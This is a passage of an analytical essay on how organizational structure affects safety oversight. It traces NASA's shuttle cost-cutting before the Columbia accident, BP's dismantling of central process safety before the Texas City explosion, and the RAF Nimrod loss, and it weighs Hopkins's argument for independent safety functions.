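Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, had to build a space station on a budget that was hardly growing. The shuttle was the obvious place to save money because it needed a huge workforce to keep it flying. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Goldin also believed in the ideas of Deming, the statistician who told manufacturers to stop relying on mass inspection. He took from Deming the principle that checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes harmful, because the people doing the work should have the main responsibility for its quality. In 1994 he told an audience that people warned him about the shuttle's safety whenever he asked for cuts, and that he thought this was "a bunch of crap".

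Deming's exception for work in which no defect is tolerable seems to cover the shuttle. By 2003, NASA's list of critical shuttle items included 4,222 items whose failure would mean losing the vehicle and its crew.

In November 1994 Goldin asked Christopher Kraft to find further savings. Three of the six members of Kraft's team had held senior jobs at companies that worked on the shuttle. One had been president of a division of Rockwell, which later owned half of the company that won the resulting contract. They knew the shuttle well, but their backgrounds may have made them less likely to think that contractors needed closer oversight.

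The team's report, which NASA published in February 1995, describes the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" that was about as safe as the technology allowed. The team thought NASA was still treating it as an experiment. Engineers kept changing the design, and every change required new tests, new procedures and new training. Crews tested backup systems before each flight even if those systems had worked perfectly on the previous flight.

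The contracts also gave companies little reason to save money. A contractor that found a cheaper way of working might earn a bonus that year, but it would then earn fees on a smaller contract in every later year.

The team based much of its case on more than 65 successful flights. About 41 of these came after Challenger, and a run of that length is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A shuttle with a 1 in 50 chance of destruction on each flight would have a 44 percent chance of completing 41 flights, and one with a 1 in 500 chance would have a 92 percent chance. The safer shuttle would therefore be only about twice as likely to produce this record. In 1989 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had put the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent, and calculated that at 98 percent NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights.

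Kraft's team considered continuing with gradual cuts or dividing the work among two or three large contractors, but preferred to give daily operations to a single company. That company would keep a share of its savings each year and pay penalties for poor performance. NASA would freeze the shuttle's design, manage any later improvements and withdraw from routine work. To avoid delay, the team suggested choosing one of the existing contractors without an open competition.

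The team wanted NASA to "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality assurance organization "without reducing safety". NASA would keep only the necessary checks and give the contractor more responsibility, but the team didn't specify which checks were necessary. It expected NASA and the contractor to find the savings themselves once they had a reason to look. NASA would still approve reductions in the requirements, but a contractor that proposed dropping a check would profit if NASA agreed.

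### One contractor and fewer inspectors

NASA asked for bids in August 1995. Rockwell and Lockheed Martin, the two largest shuttle operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance, and NASA chose it that November without a full competition. Under the Space Flight Operations Contract, which took effect in October 1996, United Space Alliance inspected the orbiters, assembled the boosters, trained astronauts and prepared the shuttle for launch. NASA still owned the shuttles and decided whether each one should fly.

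The contract rewarded United Space Alliance for launching on time and let it keep 35 percent of any money it saved. The company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. The gates were meant to solve the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which paying for one task draws effort away from another. They probably work well for injuries and damaged equipment, which happen often enough to count. They have less effect on a hazard that destroys a shuttle once in 100 flights, because the company will usually pass every gate and collect its fee whether or not it has dealt with the hazard.

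The contract also weakened an arrangement that resembled the embedded design. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews prepared the shuttle for launch, the contractor's safety inspectors reported to the managers responsible for that work. But on most critical operations, a NASA employee who answered to NASA worked beside the contractor's inspectors. If they disagreed, each could take the dispute up a separate chain of managers. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up in 1967 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, judged in its *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996) that this had worked well, partly because the NASA employee could take a longer view while the contractor dealt with the next launch.

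Under the new contract, NASA withdrew its people from direct work on tasks it considered non-critical. It described this as a move from "oversight" to "insight", which meant relying more on performance statistics and periodic checks. The contractor classified a problem as "in-family" if NASA had seen and solved it before and it didn't involve a critical safety function. It could fix these problems without asking NASA, but had to involve NASA in deciding what to do about the rest, which it called "out-of-family".

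NASA also cut the number of mandatory government inspection points by more than half, a cut that the Columbia board put at tens of thousands of inspections. One aim was to bring shuttle work into line with ISO 9000, a set of quality standards common in ordinary industry. The board thought the shuttle environment was very different from ordinary industry, and that the cuts left fewer people to make a second or third check.

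The workforce had been shrinking since before the Kraft report, as the board's figures show.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,959 | 2,195 | 1,777 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 22,387 | 17,281 | 16,291 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 25,346 | 19,476 | 18,068 | 17,462 |

NASA lost 55 percent of its shuttle staff in these years, and the contractors lost 40 percent. More than a third of the total reduction had happened by 1995, so the Kraft report gave a reason for cuts already under way. These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they don't show how many of the lost jobs were in safety. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that budget and staff cuts of about 40 percent had left the shuttle "operating too close to too many margins".

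The contract saved less than its supporters had promised. In 1996 they expected it to save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, it saved a total of only a little over $1 billion in its first six years, partly because the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama successfully resisted handing over its contracts for the engines, boosters and fuel tank.

### Warnings and reassurances

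The Advisory Panel objected to the Kraft report within three months, telling NASA in May 1995 that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The Kraft team had used the term "safety shield" for the habit of using safety staff to avoid decisions. The Panel resented the suggestion that people with honest reservations were hiding behind such a shield, and thought it "extremely callous" because one more accident would end the program.

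José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that August. He explained that NASA had always used two engineering teams there, one from the government and one from the contractor, which checked each other's work. He admitted that this was expensive but considered it the most important reason for the shuttle's success. He thought NASA's plan to save money by removing these checks was the biggest threat to the crews since Challenger.

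Bryan O'Connor, who managed the shuttle program from headquarters, objected to a different change. After Challenger, NASA had moved control of the program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to Washington, so that rivalry between the centers would not keep bad news from senior managers. Goldin moved it back in 1996. O'Connor argued that this restored the flawed pre-Challenger structure, and he resigned when Goldin overruled him.

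NASA also had reasons to feel reassured. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration concluded that NASA had achieved its early cuts mainly through efficiencies, with little effect on the program's content or capabilities. NASA's own review found that it could cut the workforce by another 5,900 people without compromising safety. These findings may have been reasonable for the cuts they covered, but they did not show how many later cuts the program could absorb.

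In 1996 the White House asked for a review of the restructuring, and Goldin assigned it to the Advisory Panel. The Panel concluded in November that streamlining the program had "not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". This left open the possibility that risk had risen but remained acceptable. The Panel also made 22 recommendations, including that NASA keep people on the work floor, reduce the amount of work before reducing staff, and retain the final say over whether a problem was in-family.

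The Panel judged independence by whether safety staff reported outside the teams they checked, whether people had another route for raising concerns, and whether anyone made independent assessments. Reporting lines had changed little. NASA's safety staff still reported to the directors of their centres, and the contractor's still reported to managers in charge of operations. Several people told the Panel that NASA had missed an opportunity to make the contractor's safety staff more independent, and the Panel agreed, although it thought another reorganization might do more harm than good. It found that the alternative route for raising concerns had weakened, because contractor employees would work beside fewer NASA colleagues they could confide in. Independent assessment had grown a little, through new groups at both organizations.

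These questions left out who paid the safety staff, which the US General Accounting Office (GAO) had examined in 1990. GAO, which investigates government spending for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and concluded that NASA had no "independent and effective safety organization". It recommended central funding, which NASA never adopted. Kraft's team may have been right in 1995 that the safety staff was too large, and GAO right that it was too dependent, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them freer to disagree with the program that pays them.

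The Panel also recommended keeping NASA's announced policy that "anyone involved can stop a Space Shuttle launch". This policy is close to saying that safety is everyone's job, and the Panel treated it as a supplement to its other recommendations. The Panel was more worried about what would happen once the current managers left. They had known one another for years and could settle problems informally, but their successors might not, and NASA might lose the experience it needed to judge the contractor's work. The Panel warned NASA not to let an apparently smooth start mislead it.

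Three years later, after several close calls, NASA set up a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. The team found that NASA was using past success to justify greater risks, that its desire to cut costs was eroding its risk management, and that its safety organization was not independent enough. The team wanted safety staff to be an independent oversight body again, not just auditors. By early 2000 NASA had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and announced that its human spaceflight centres would hire several hundred people.

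In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed requiring three "keys" for each launch, held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety organization. NASA launched Columbia the following January without having made this change.

### What the board found

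A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during the launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation board, said the organizational cause was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

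NASA initially told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. NASA policy made program and project managers responsible for safety. Headquarters set the requirements, and the managers organized the safety work as they saw fit. The headquarters safety office screened preparations for each flight and signed the certificate of readiness, but it lacked direct authority over safety staff at the centres. The shuttle's program manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had only one safety staff member.

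The programs bought safety services from each centre's safety office, so the amount of safety work depended partly on how much a program could afford. The board described the programs as sustaining "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". A safety engineer in Houston formally reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle program, much as the Panel had found in 1996, but her office needed the program's money to employ her.

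One division chief at Johnson held four positions across the program, the centre and headquarters. He advised the shuttle program on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, so the board could describe him as independently assessing his own activities. Even a very conscientious person would have found it hard to challenge his own advice.

Kennedy came closest to full integration. It had split up its safety organization and moved the staff into the directorate that prepared the shuttle for launch. The board thought this reduced effective oversight, because quality inspectors might become too familiar with the programs they checked.

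The safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses. If they doubted an engineering argument, they could approve it anyway or try to win a committee debate against people who nearly always had more information. This resembles the "empty gun" that Woods describes, except that NASA's safety staff also had trouble raising objections. The board thought that in a strong safety culture the safety staff would have had the authority to test whether the panels on the wing's leading edge could withstand a foam strike. Nobody ran this test until the board did after the accident.

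Nobody in the program's management was responsible for a complete picture of the shuttle's risks. Since 2001, NASA had not required Boeing, which analysed hazards for the contractor, to consider the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing looked only at individual subsystems. This arrangement could miss hazards like foam, which came from the fuel tank but damaged the orbiter.

### The foam debate

Foam had also broken off the tank on a flight in October 2002 and struck one of the boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers accepted earlier arguments, restated, that foam was not dangerous, and the shuttle flew. Nobody mentioned the October strike at the review for Columbia's flight. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the flight, looked up the earlier rationale and called it "lousy" in an email.

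Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to judge the damage to Columbia and asked for pictures of the wing. Program managers refused because they thought the pictures were unnecessary. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had described the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986, after NASA had required a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch.

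The team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model could properly handle. Boeing had recently moved this analysis from California to Houston, and Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did it without guidance from their more experienced colleagues. The program had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase the risk to flights. In 1996 the Panel had worried about turnover among managers and NASA's own experts, but it also happened among a contractor's analysts.

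The Mission Management Team heard a three-minute summary of the engineers' 40-minute briefing, and its leader hurried to conclude that foam did not threaten the flight. A senior manager who heard only the summary would not have learned how far outside Crater's limits the analysis had gone.

The board had expected to find safety staff closely involved in the readiness review, the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team, but found that the program's safety processes had been silent. Safety staff offered no additional oversight when engineers used Crater on debris far too large for it. The board also found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

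Worried engineers at Johnson and at the Langley Research Center in Virginia exchanged emails about the strike and what it might mean for the landing, but the emails didn't reach the Mission Management Team. Some engineers worked after hours to simulate a landing with blown tyres, which the board took as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the subject through official channels. These engineers treated safety as their job. They had the knowledge that supporters of integration credit to people close to the work, and they showed more concern than the safety staff, but they had no way to make senior managers listen.

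A safety office with its own budget and the right to address the Mission Management Team might have passed the engineers' concern upward and ordered pictures of the wing. We can't know whether this would have saved the crew. Managers told the board that they couldn't have done anything about the damage, although they had never studied the question. An independent office would probably have done the most good before the launch, when it could have rejected the rationale for flying after the October foam strike.

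### How much the restructuring explains

By 2003 foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. For several of those years NASA had the large safety staff that Kraft's team complained about, and the foam problem still wasn't solved. The Rogers Commission had also found a "silent" safety program in 1986, so the cuts of the 1990s can't fully explain the accident. The cuts coincided with a tight budget, two changes in who managed the shuttle program, and pressure to launch parts of the space station on schedule, so there is no good way to measure how much each contributed.

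Some of the board's findings support Kraft's team. The board found that safety practices were effective on the "shop floor", where people close to the work should do best. It also described parts of the safety system as unnecessarily bureaucratic. NASA's databases were so hard to use that only specialists could get much out of them, and the list of critical items had thousands of entries, too many to manage easily. The board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice, which is similar to Sagan's argument about guards.

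But the "safety shield" argument fits the accident badly. The managers who dealt with the foam made their own decisions, confidently and with little reference to the safety staff. If anything, they were too willing to accept the risk. Removing the safety office would hardly have made them feel more responsible, since they weren't relying on it.

NASA also still had a safety organization in 2003, with offices at headquarters and at its centres, so Columbia is a better test of a safety organization that depends on the program it checks than of having none. Someone who wants to close safety departments could reasonably say that this one had failed and that its budget would have been better spent elsewhere. As in the pump company example, the reviewers nearly always followed the team, so removing them would have made little difference. The same reasoning implies that making them independent would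 have made a large difference, provided they had the skill to find problems.

Even Kennedy's reorganization is weak evidence about integration. The board expected the inspectors' closeness to the program to do harm, but it didn't trace the accident to anything they had missed, and most of the debate about the foam took place elsewhere.

### An authority outside the program

After considering better policies and procedures, or grounding the shuttle for good, the board decided to recommend a change in NASA's structure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*, it wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for an independent technical engineering authority and an independent safety program before the shuttle flew again. Headquarters would fund them directly, outside the shuttle's budget. They would check that the shuttle was ready for launch, decide which faults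 counted as anomalies that needed attention, and have the sole right to waive technical requirements.

These powers correspond to the failures in the foam debate. Before 2003, the program could judge for itself whether foam was an anomaly, approve its own reasons for flying, and influence how much checking it paid for. Under the recommended arrangement, a program manager who wanted to launch after the October strike would have needed permission from engineers whose jobs didn't depend on the schedule.

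The board wanted more than a larger safety office. It admired Naval Reactors, where the engineers who owned the technical requirements were also responsible for safety, which was not "merely relegated to an independent safety organization". It also studied SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, in which a separate office checked compliance. In both programs, people outside the project controlled the requirements and the money for checking that they were met.

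The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that independently reviews launches for the US Air Force, from the design requirements to an evaluation after the flight. It had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and according to the board, it was under no cost or schedule pressure. The board credited its reviews with helping to reduce the failure rate of the Air Force's unmanned rockets to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector.

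That fivefold difference comes from one of the few direct comparisons between launches with and without such a reviewer. The comparison is rough because Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets, funding and customers' patience with delays. The reviewer could still account for much of the difference. A group that large could do its own calculations, which NASA's safety staff could not.

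NASA eventually set up its technical authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the reform, because a shuttle with a 1 in 50 chance of destruction on each flight would have a 64 percent chance of completing 22 flights. The 41 successful flights were weak evidence for Kraft's team for the same reason.

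Tracking waivers would be a quicker way to test whether such an authority is working. At the time of the Columbia accident, 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items had waivers, and more than 36 percent of these waivers had gone ten years without a review. An outsider could count how many old waivers the engineers reopen each year, how many they refuse to renew, and how often a project manager gets a refusal overturned.

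## BP and the Royal Air Force: safety handed to business units and project teams

NASA still had a headquarters safety office when it lost Columbia, but two other organizations went further in the same years. BP, the British oil company, broke up a central safety group it had acquired in a merger and gave the work to its separate businesses. Britain's Ministry of Defence moved responsibility for the safety of its aircraft from chains of specialist engineers to project teams. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in 2005, and a fire aboard a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod killed 14 in 2006. Both organizations were also cutting costs, so any explanation that blames the new structure has to account for those cuts too.

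### How BP divided itself up

BP ran its operations as separate businesses called business units, and a refinery was usually one of them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), each unit's leader ran it and was accountable for its results, with support from head office and groups of fellow managers. A performance contract that affected the leader's bonus provided motivation. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that refinery managers had wide latitude, including when safety goals competed with budgets and schedules.

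One good reason to run a company this way is that a refinery manager knows which pumps are failing and can act without waiting for London. Another is that one person answers for cost, output and safety, so nobody can blame head office when a unit misses a target. BP had also grown quickly by merging with companies that had their own ways of managing, and it needed a common set of rules for them. Hopkins, a sociologist who argues that structure matters more than campaigns, describes BP as one of the most decentralized of the big oil companies. He objects that its engineers worked under line managers, who weighed any recommended practice against production and cost as soon as an engineer proposed it.

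Amoco, an American oil company, had a large corporate safety department. It included a group for process safety, which means preventing rare, large releases, fires and explosions rather than everyday injuries such as falls. The group reported to the senior vice-president in charge of the oil business and wrote detailed standards for the refineries. After merging with Amoco in 1999, BP dismantled this structure. It did much the same to the central safety system of ARCO, another American company, which it acquired in 2000.

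BP split the process safety work among different parts of the company. Voluntary committees took over some of the old group's role, but they mostly shared good practice informally. BP stopped updating Amoco's engineering specifications, although the former Amoco refineries went on using them. These changes saved money, but Baker's panel concluded that they left "a number of weak process safety voices" that couldn't influence strategic decisions, and BP had no senior leader for process safety in its refining business.

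At Texas City, a former Amoco refinery, the process safety group had a manager and four coordinators. They oversaw the system for reviewing 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the refinery each year, more than one per person per working day, and led all the studies of what could go wrong in each unit. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, their manager reported to the site's head of health, safety and environment, who didn't understand process safety and had little interest in learning about it. The process safety manager also found it hard to raise concerns outside the site.

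In 2004 this manager and two other BP engineers published an article on a series of accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They argued that injury counts are a poor measure of the risk of a major accident, and that companies need separate measures for process safety.

### Who could overrule a refinery manager

Executives above the refinery could overrule its manager on spending. In 1999 the head of BP's refining and marketing business told his managers to cut their cash costs by 25 percent, and said this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery's leader thought the cut was unsafe after years of cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target, cutting maintenance and inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

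Nobody outside the refinery had comparable power over its safety. When BP issued a company-wide process safety standard in 2001, Texas City reviewed its own program, decided it already met the standard and changed nothing. BP's auditors visited in 2001 and 2004 and found overdue repairs and out-of-date procedures, but left the refinery to plan the fixes itself. The refinery also reported on its own performance, and the refining division combined its report with those of other refineries before sending a summary upwards. The division's summary for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and didn't mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

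BP had therefore delegated responsibility for safety much more fully than control of the money. In late 2004 the executives asked for another 25 percent cut. The refinery's leader, who had just commissioned a survey to learn the "brutal facts" about its safety, told them it was too deep and won back less than half of it. He was a line manager taking responsibility for safety, as supporters of integration would want. A technical authority with the power to forbid running certain equipment without repairs would have taken away some of his decisions, but it would also have given him a much better argument for the money.

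### A record-low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at Texas City after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower's relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m., probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The people who died were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the vent drum, according to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board press release. Managers knew before the startup that the tower's level instrument was faulty.

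Texas City's recordable injury rate was about a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers told a visiting executive that it was the best ever. The official rate excludes deaths. It is also a poor measure of explosion risk, because gloves and seat belts prevent injuries without reducing the danger from a tower with a broken level gauge. Between 2002 and 2004, while the injury rate looked good, leaks and spills from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP tracked this number but didn't use it to manage the refinery.

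At BP's Texas City refinery, half of the bonus plan depended on costs and a tenth on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people paid this way will neglect the unrewarded task, and one change at the refinery came close to testing this. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the share of process safety actions that staff finished on time. After the refinery removed this measure, the share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The process safety manager linked the fall to the new formula, though growing budget pressure may also have contributed.

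The refinery's main safety program applied "safety is everyone's job" almost literally. Workers watched one another and commented on unsafe acts, recording 48,000 observations in 2004. The program didn't usually examine equipment, safety systems or managers' decisions. Consultants who surveyed the refinery that winter reported that workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The consultants had never seen such intense worry about catastrophic accidents among the people "closest to the valve". The refinery safety department's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

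People at every level of the refinery knew about the danger, so a lack of shared concern can't explain the accident. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

### A central function after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. That September BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function whose head would report to him. It would place its own specialists in refineries and drilling projects, hold them all to common standards, and audit them. It could also intervene in any of BP's technical activities. For the last three months of 2010, BP based its performance bonuses entirely on safety.

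The new arrangement nearly reversed what BP had done after the Amoco merger. Under it, someone who knew what Texas City's process safety manager knew would have had a boss outside the refinery and a way to challenge the startup.

BP has reorganized since the 2010 reform, most sweepingly in 2020, when it replaced its separate divisions for oil production and refining. The safety function's name alone doesn't show whether it kept its powers. In September 2022, a release of flammable liquid caused a fire that killed two workers at a refinery BP operated in Toledo, Ohio, but one accident doesn't show that the reform failed.

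### The Nimrod's project team

Britain's armed forces used to manage airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely, through chains of engineers, which in the RAF led up to a chief engineer. After a defence review in 1998, the Ministry of Defence reorganized by project instead of by function, according to an account the Society of Petroleum Engineers wrote for its own industry. The ministry also merged the support organizations of the army, navy and air force into larger ones. Each integrated project team handled the contracts, maintenance, budget and safety of one type of aircraft.

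Supporters expected a single team to manage an aircraft through its whole life, without passing decisions back and forth between departments. The ministry's slogan for buying equipment was "faster, cheaper, better", almost the same as NASA's. Saving money was a large part of the purpose. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the official review of the accident, lists the financial pressures on the ministry, including a goal of cutting its logistics organization's costs by 20 percent between 2000 and 2006.

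On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the causes. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces part of his 2009 review, says that the presence of enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and that most of the wreckage later disappeared. Investigators still had photographs and recording equipment, and they concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air pipe.

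The ministry already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that sets out a system's hazards and presents evidence that the system is safe enough to use. It should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, drew it up with the project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified without making this clear to the ministry, and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team's leader had left the task to a fairly junior colleague. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, much as Kraft's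 team had drawn confidence from the shuttle's successful flights.

QinetiQ was the independent reviewer of the safety case, but on Haddon-Cave's account it simply followed the project team. In the pump company model, this puts the chance of the second reviewer following the team close to 1, so QinetiQ's review added almost nothing. The ministry would probably have been better off with no adviser, because it might then have noticed that nobody had checked the work.

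Haddon-Cave also concluded that "unending cuts and change" had diluted the ministry's airworthiness regime and distracted people from it, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A news report archived by News Sniffer says a former senior RAF officer told him that in the 1990s, under the chief engineer, you had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 you had to be "on top of your budget if you wanted to ...".

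In a 2013 speech published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which aimed to clarify responsibilities and simplify procedures. The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, which began work in 2010. It writes the rules for military flying and inspects the organizations that must follow them, but doesn't operate or buy aircraft. Named senior commanders, called duty holders, are personally responsible for the risk to life in their operations. The reform therefore made operational commanders more strictly responsible for safety, while taking away their power to decide whether they were managing it well enough.

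### Hopkins's argument

BP is one of Hopkins's main examples of how structure creates culture. He argues that decentralized structures let profit and production take precedence over safety, while central control of risk encourages a culture of operational excellence. He suggests judging what an organization considers important by what it centralizes. At BP this included financial targets but very little process safety.

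He also explains how bad news gets lost. Savitha Balu, whose thesis examines his argument about Texas City, describes it as a problem of intermediaries. A warning sent up the operational hierarchy passes through managers with commercial priorities, any of whom can discount it. If a refinery has four managers between the specialist and the chief executive, and each passes on 70 percent of the warnings they receive, about a quarter reach the top (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Specialists with a separate reporting line can bypass these managers, although their own bosses may filter warnings too.

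According to Safety Solutions, Hopkins wants the reporting line to end with a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to set and impose how people work. He thinks companies prefer safety culture campaigns partly because these leave the organization chart unchanged. He claims that structure determines culture "to a large extent". SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) calls this focus on structure a radical departure from his earlier books on culture.

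Figures from Baker's panel allow a limited test of this. The panel surveyed workers at all five of BP's American refineries, which shared the same corporate structure.

| Refinery | Owner before BP's mergers | Operators who disagreed that the refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns | Operators who disagreed that managers cared more about correcting hazards than assigning blame |
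|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | BP | 30% | 50% |
| Texas City | Amoco | 23% | 46% |
| Whiting | Amoco | 9% | 25% |
| Carson | ARCO | 8% | 16% |
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 1% | 7% |

Whiting and Texas City had the same two owners in succession, yet their numbers differed widely, which suggests that corporate structure doesn't determine a refinery's culture within a few years. Part of the reason may be that Whiting had four managers in the previous six years and Texas City had eight. Texas City's workers also answered after the explosion, which may have affected their responses.

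Other features of the table support Hopkins. The refinery with the worst results had belonged to BP before the mergers, so it had operated under BP's system the longest. The two with the best results came from ARCO, which had managed safety centrally, and the panel thought that their good cultures largely dated from before BP bought them. A structure may take many years to change a culture, so a company could dissolve its safety department and see no difference in its surveys for a long time. But five refineries are too few to separate the effect of structure from local history, and many workers at Whiting said they felt more comfortable reporting problems under BP than they had under Amoco.

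### Money as a rival explanation

Texas City was already in decline before BP dismantled Amoco's process safety group. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41 percent and its fixed costs by 52 percent, though Amoco still had its central group for most of those years. In 1991 and again in 1993, Amoco planners proposed getting rid of vent stacks like the one that later released the liquid, but the company didn't pay for the work. The central group was strong and had good standards, but it couldn't make the company fund them, so it didn't protect the refinery from budget cuts.

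There is evidence of a similar pattern in BP's Alaska operations. Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the Chemical Safety Board, quoted a consultant's report on BP's corrosion problems there in testimony to Congress (Merritt, 2007). The report found that a series of reorganizations from 2002 to 2004 had aimed at cutting costs and that budgets depended largely on "affordability (vs. necessity)". However, the cuts and the reorganizations again happened together.

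The Chemical Safety Board's investigation of Texas City concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. Baker's panel said it lacked enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety for budgetary reasons, but it believed BP hadn't always provided enough. BP had raised maintenance spending at Texas City by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns.

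According to a critic, Haddon-Cave's account of the RAF has a similar weakness. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a campaigner's web page, claims that the direct airworthiness budget was cut by 28 percent three times in a row from 1991, while the chief engineer's chain was still in place. Those cuts would leave 37 percent of the original budget. The page adds that the later 20 percent savings, which Haddon-Cave criticized, had little or no effect on airworthiness. If this is right, the old functional chain was already failing before the project teams replaced it, and restoring it wouldn't have been enough. The campaigner has long been in dispute with the ministry, so the claims need independent confirmation.

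Structure and money aren't entirely separate causes, because structure determines who can resist a cut. At BP, resistance depended on the character of each refinery's leader, and decentralization gave the one who refused the full 25 percent cut in 1999 the freedom to do so. A central safety office with power over budgets might have protected all the refineries, but one that was short of money or eager to please the chief executive might have overruled that leader.

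### Longford and Alcoa

Companies with strong central safety systems have had disasters too. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of Victoria's gas supply for about two weeks. Esso Australia belonged to Exxon, which was known for applying one safety management system throughout the company. Esso had planned a detailed study of the plant's hazards but never carried it out. In 1992 it had also moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, so the operators had no engineers on site to ask during the emergency. The accident, which Hopkins wrote a book about, fits his later recommendation with Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo that specialists should work at the site and report elsewhere. But it counts against any simple rule that centralizing makes a company safer.

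The aluminium producer Alcoa is the best-known success of the opposite approach. Paul O'Neill, its chief executive from 1987 to 1999, made worker safety his first priority and held the managers of each business responsible for it. When someone got hurt, the head of that business had to tell him within 24 hours and explain how to prevent it from happening again. Injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day fell from about 1.9 to about 0.2 per 100 workers per year.

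O'Neill's system at Alcoa, like DuPont's, made line managers responsible for safety, but it wasn't decentralized as BP was. Bad news went straight to O'Neill, the chief executive, without a division's staff first combining it with other information, and he acted on it. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive who hadn't reported that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. A company that copies Alcoa's line responsibility without this attention from the chief executive is copying only part of the system, and that attention may not last when the chief executive leaves.

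Alcoa succeeded at reducing injuries, which BP had also been doing at Texas City. Aluminium plants have process safety hazards too, such as explosions of molten metal, and a falling injury rate doesn't show that Alcoa controlled those equally well. The 24-hour rule could be adapted to these hazards if it covered warning signs as well as injuries. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, operators filled the same tower above the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters of its startups. They didn't report these events, and managers didn't look for them in the computer records. A rule like O'Neill's that covered warning signs would have required a report of each one to the chief executive by the next day.

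### Investigating only the disasters

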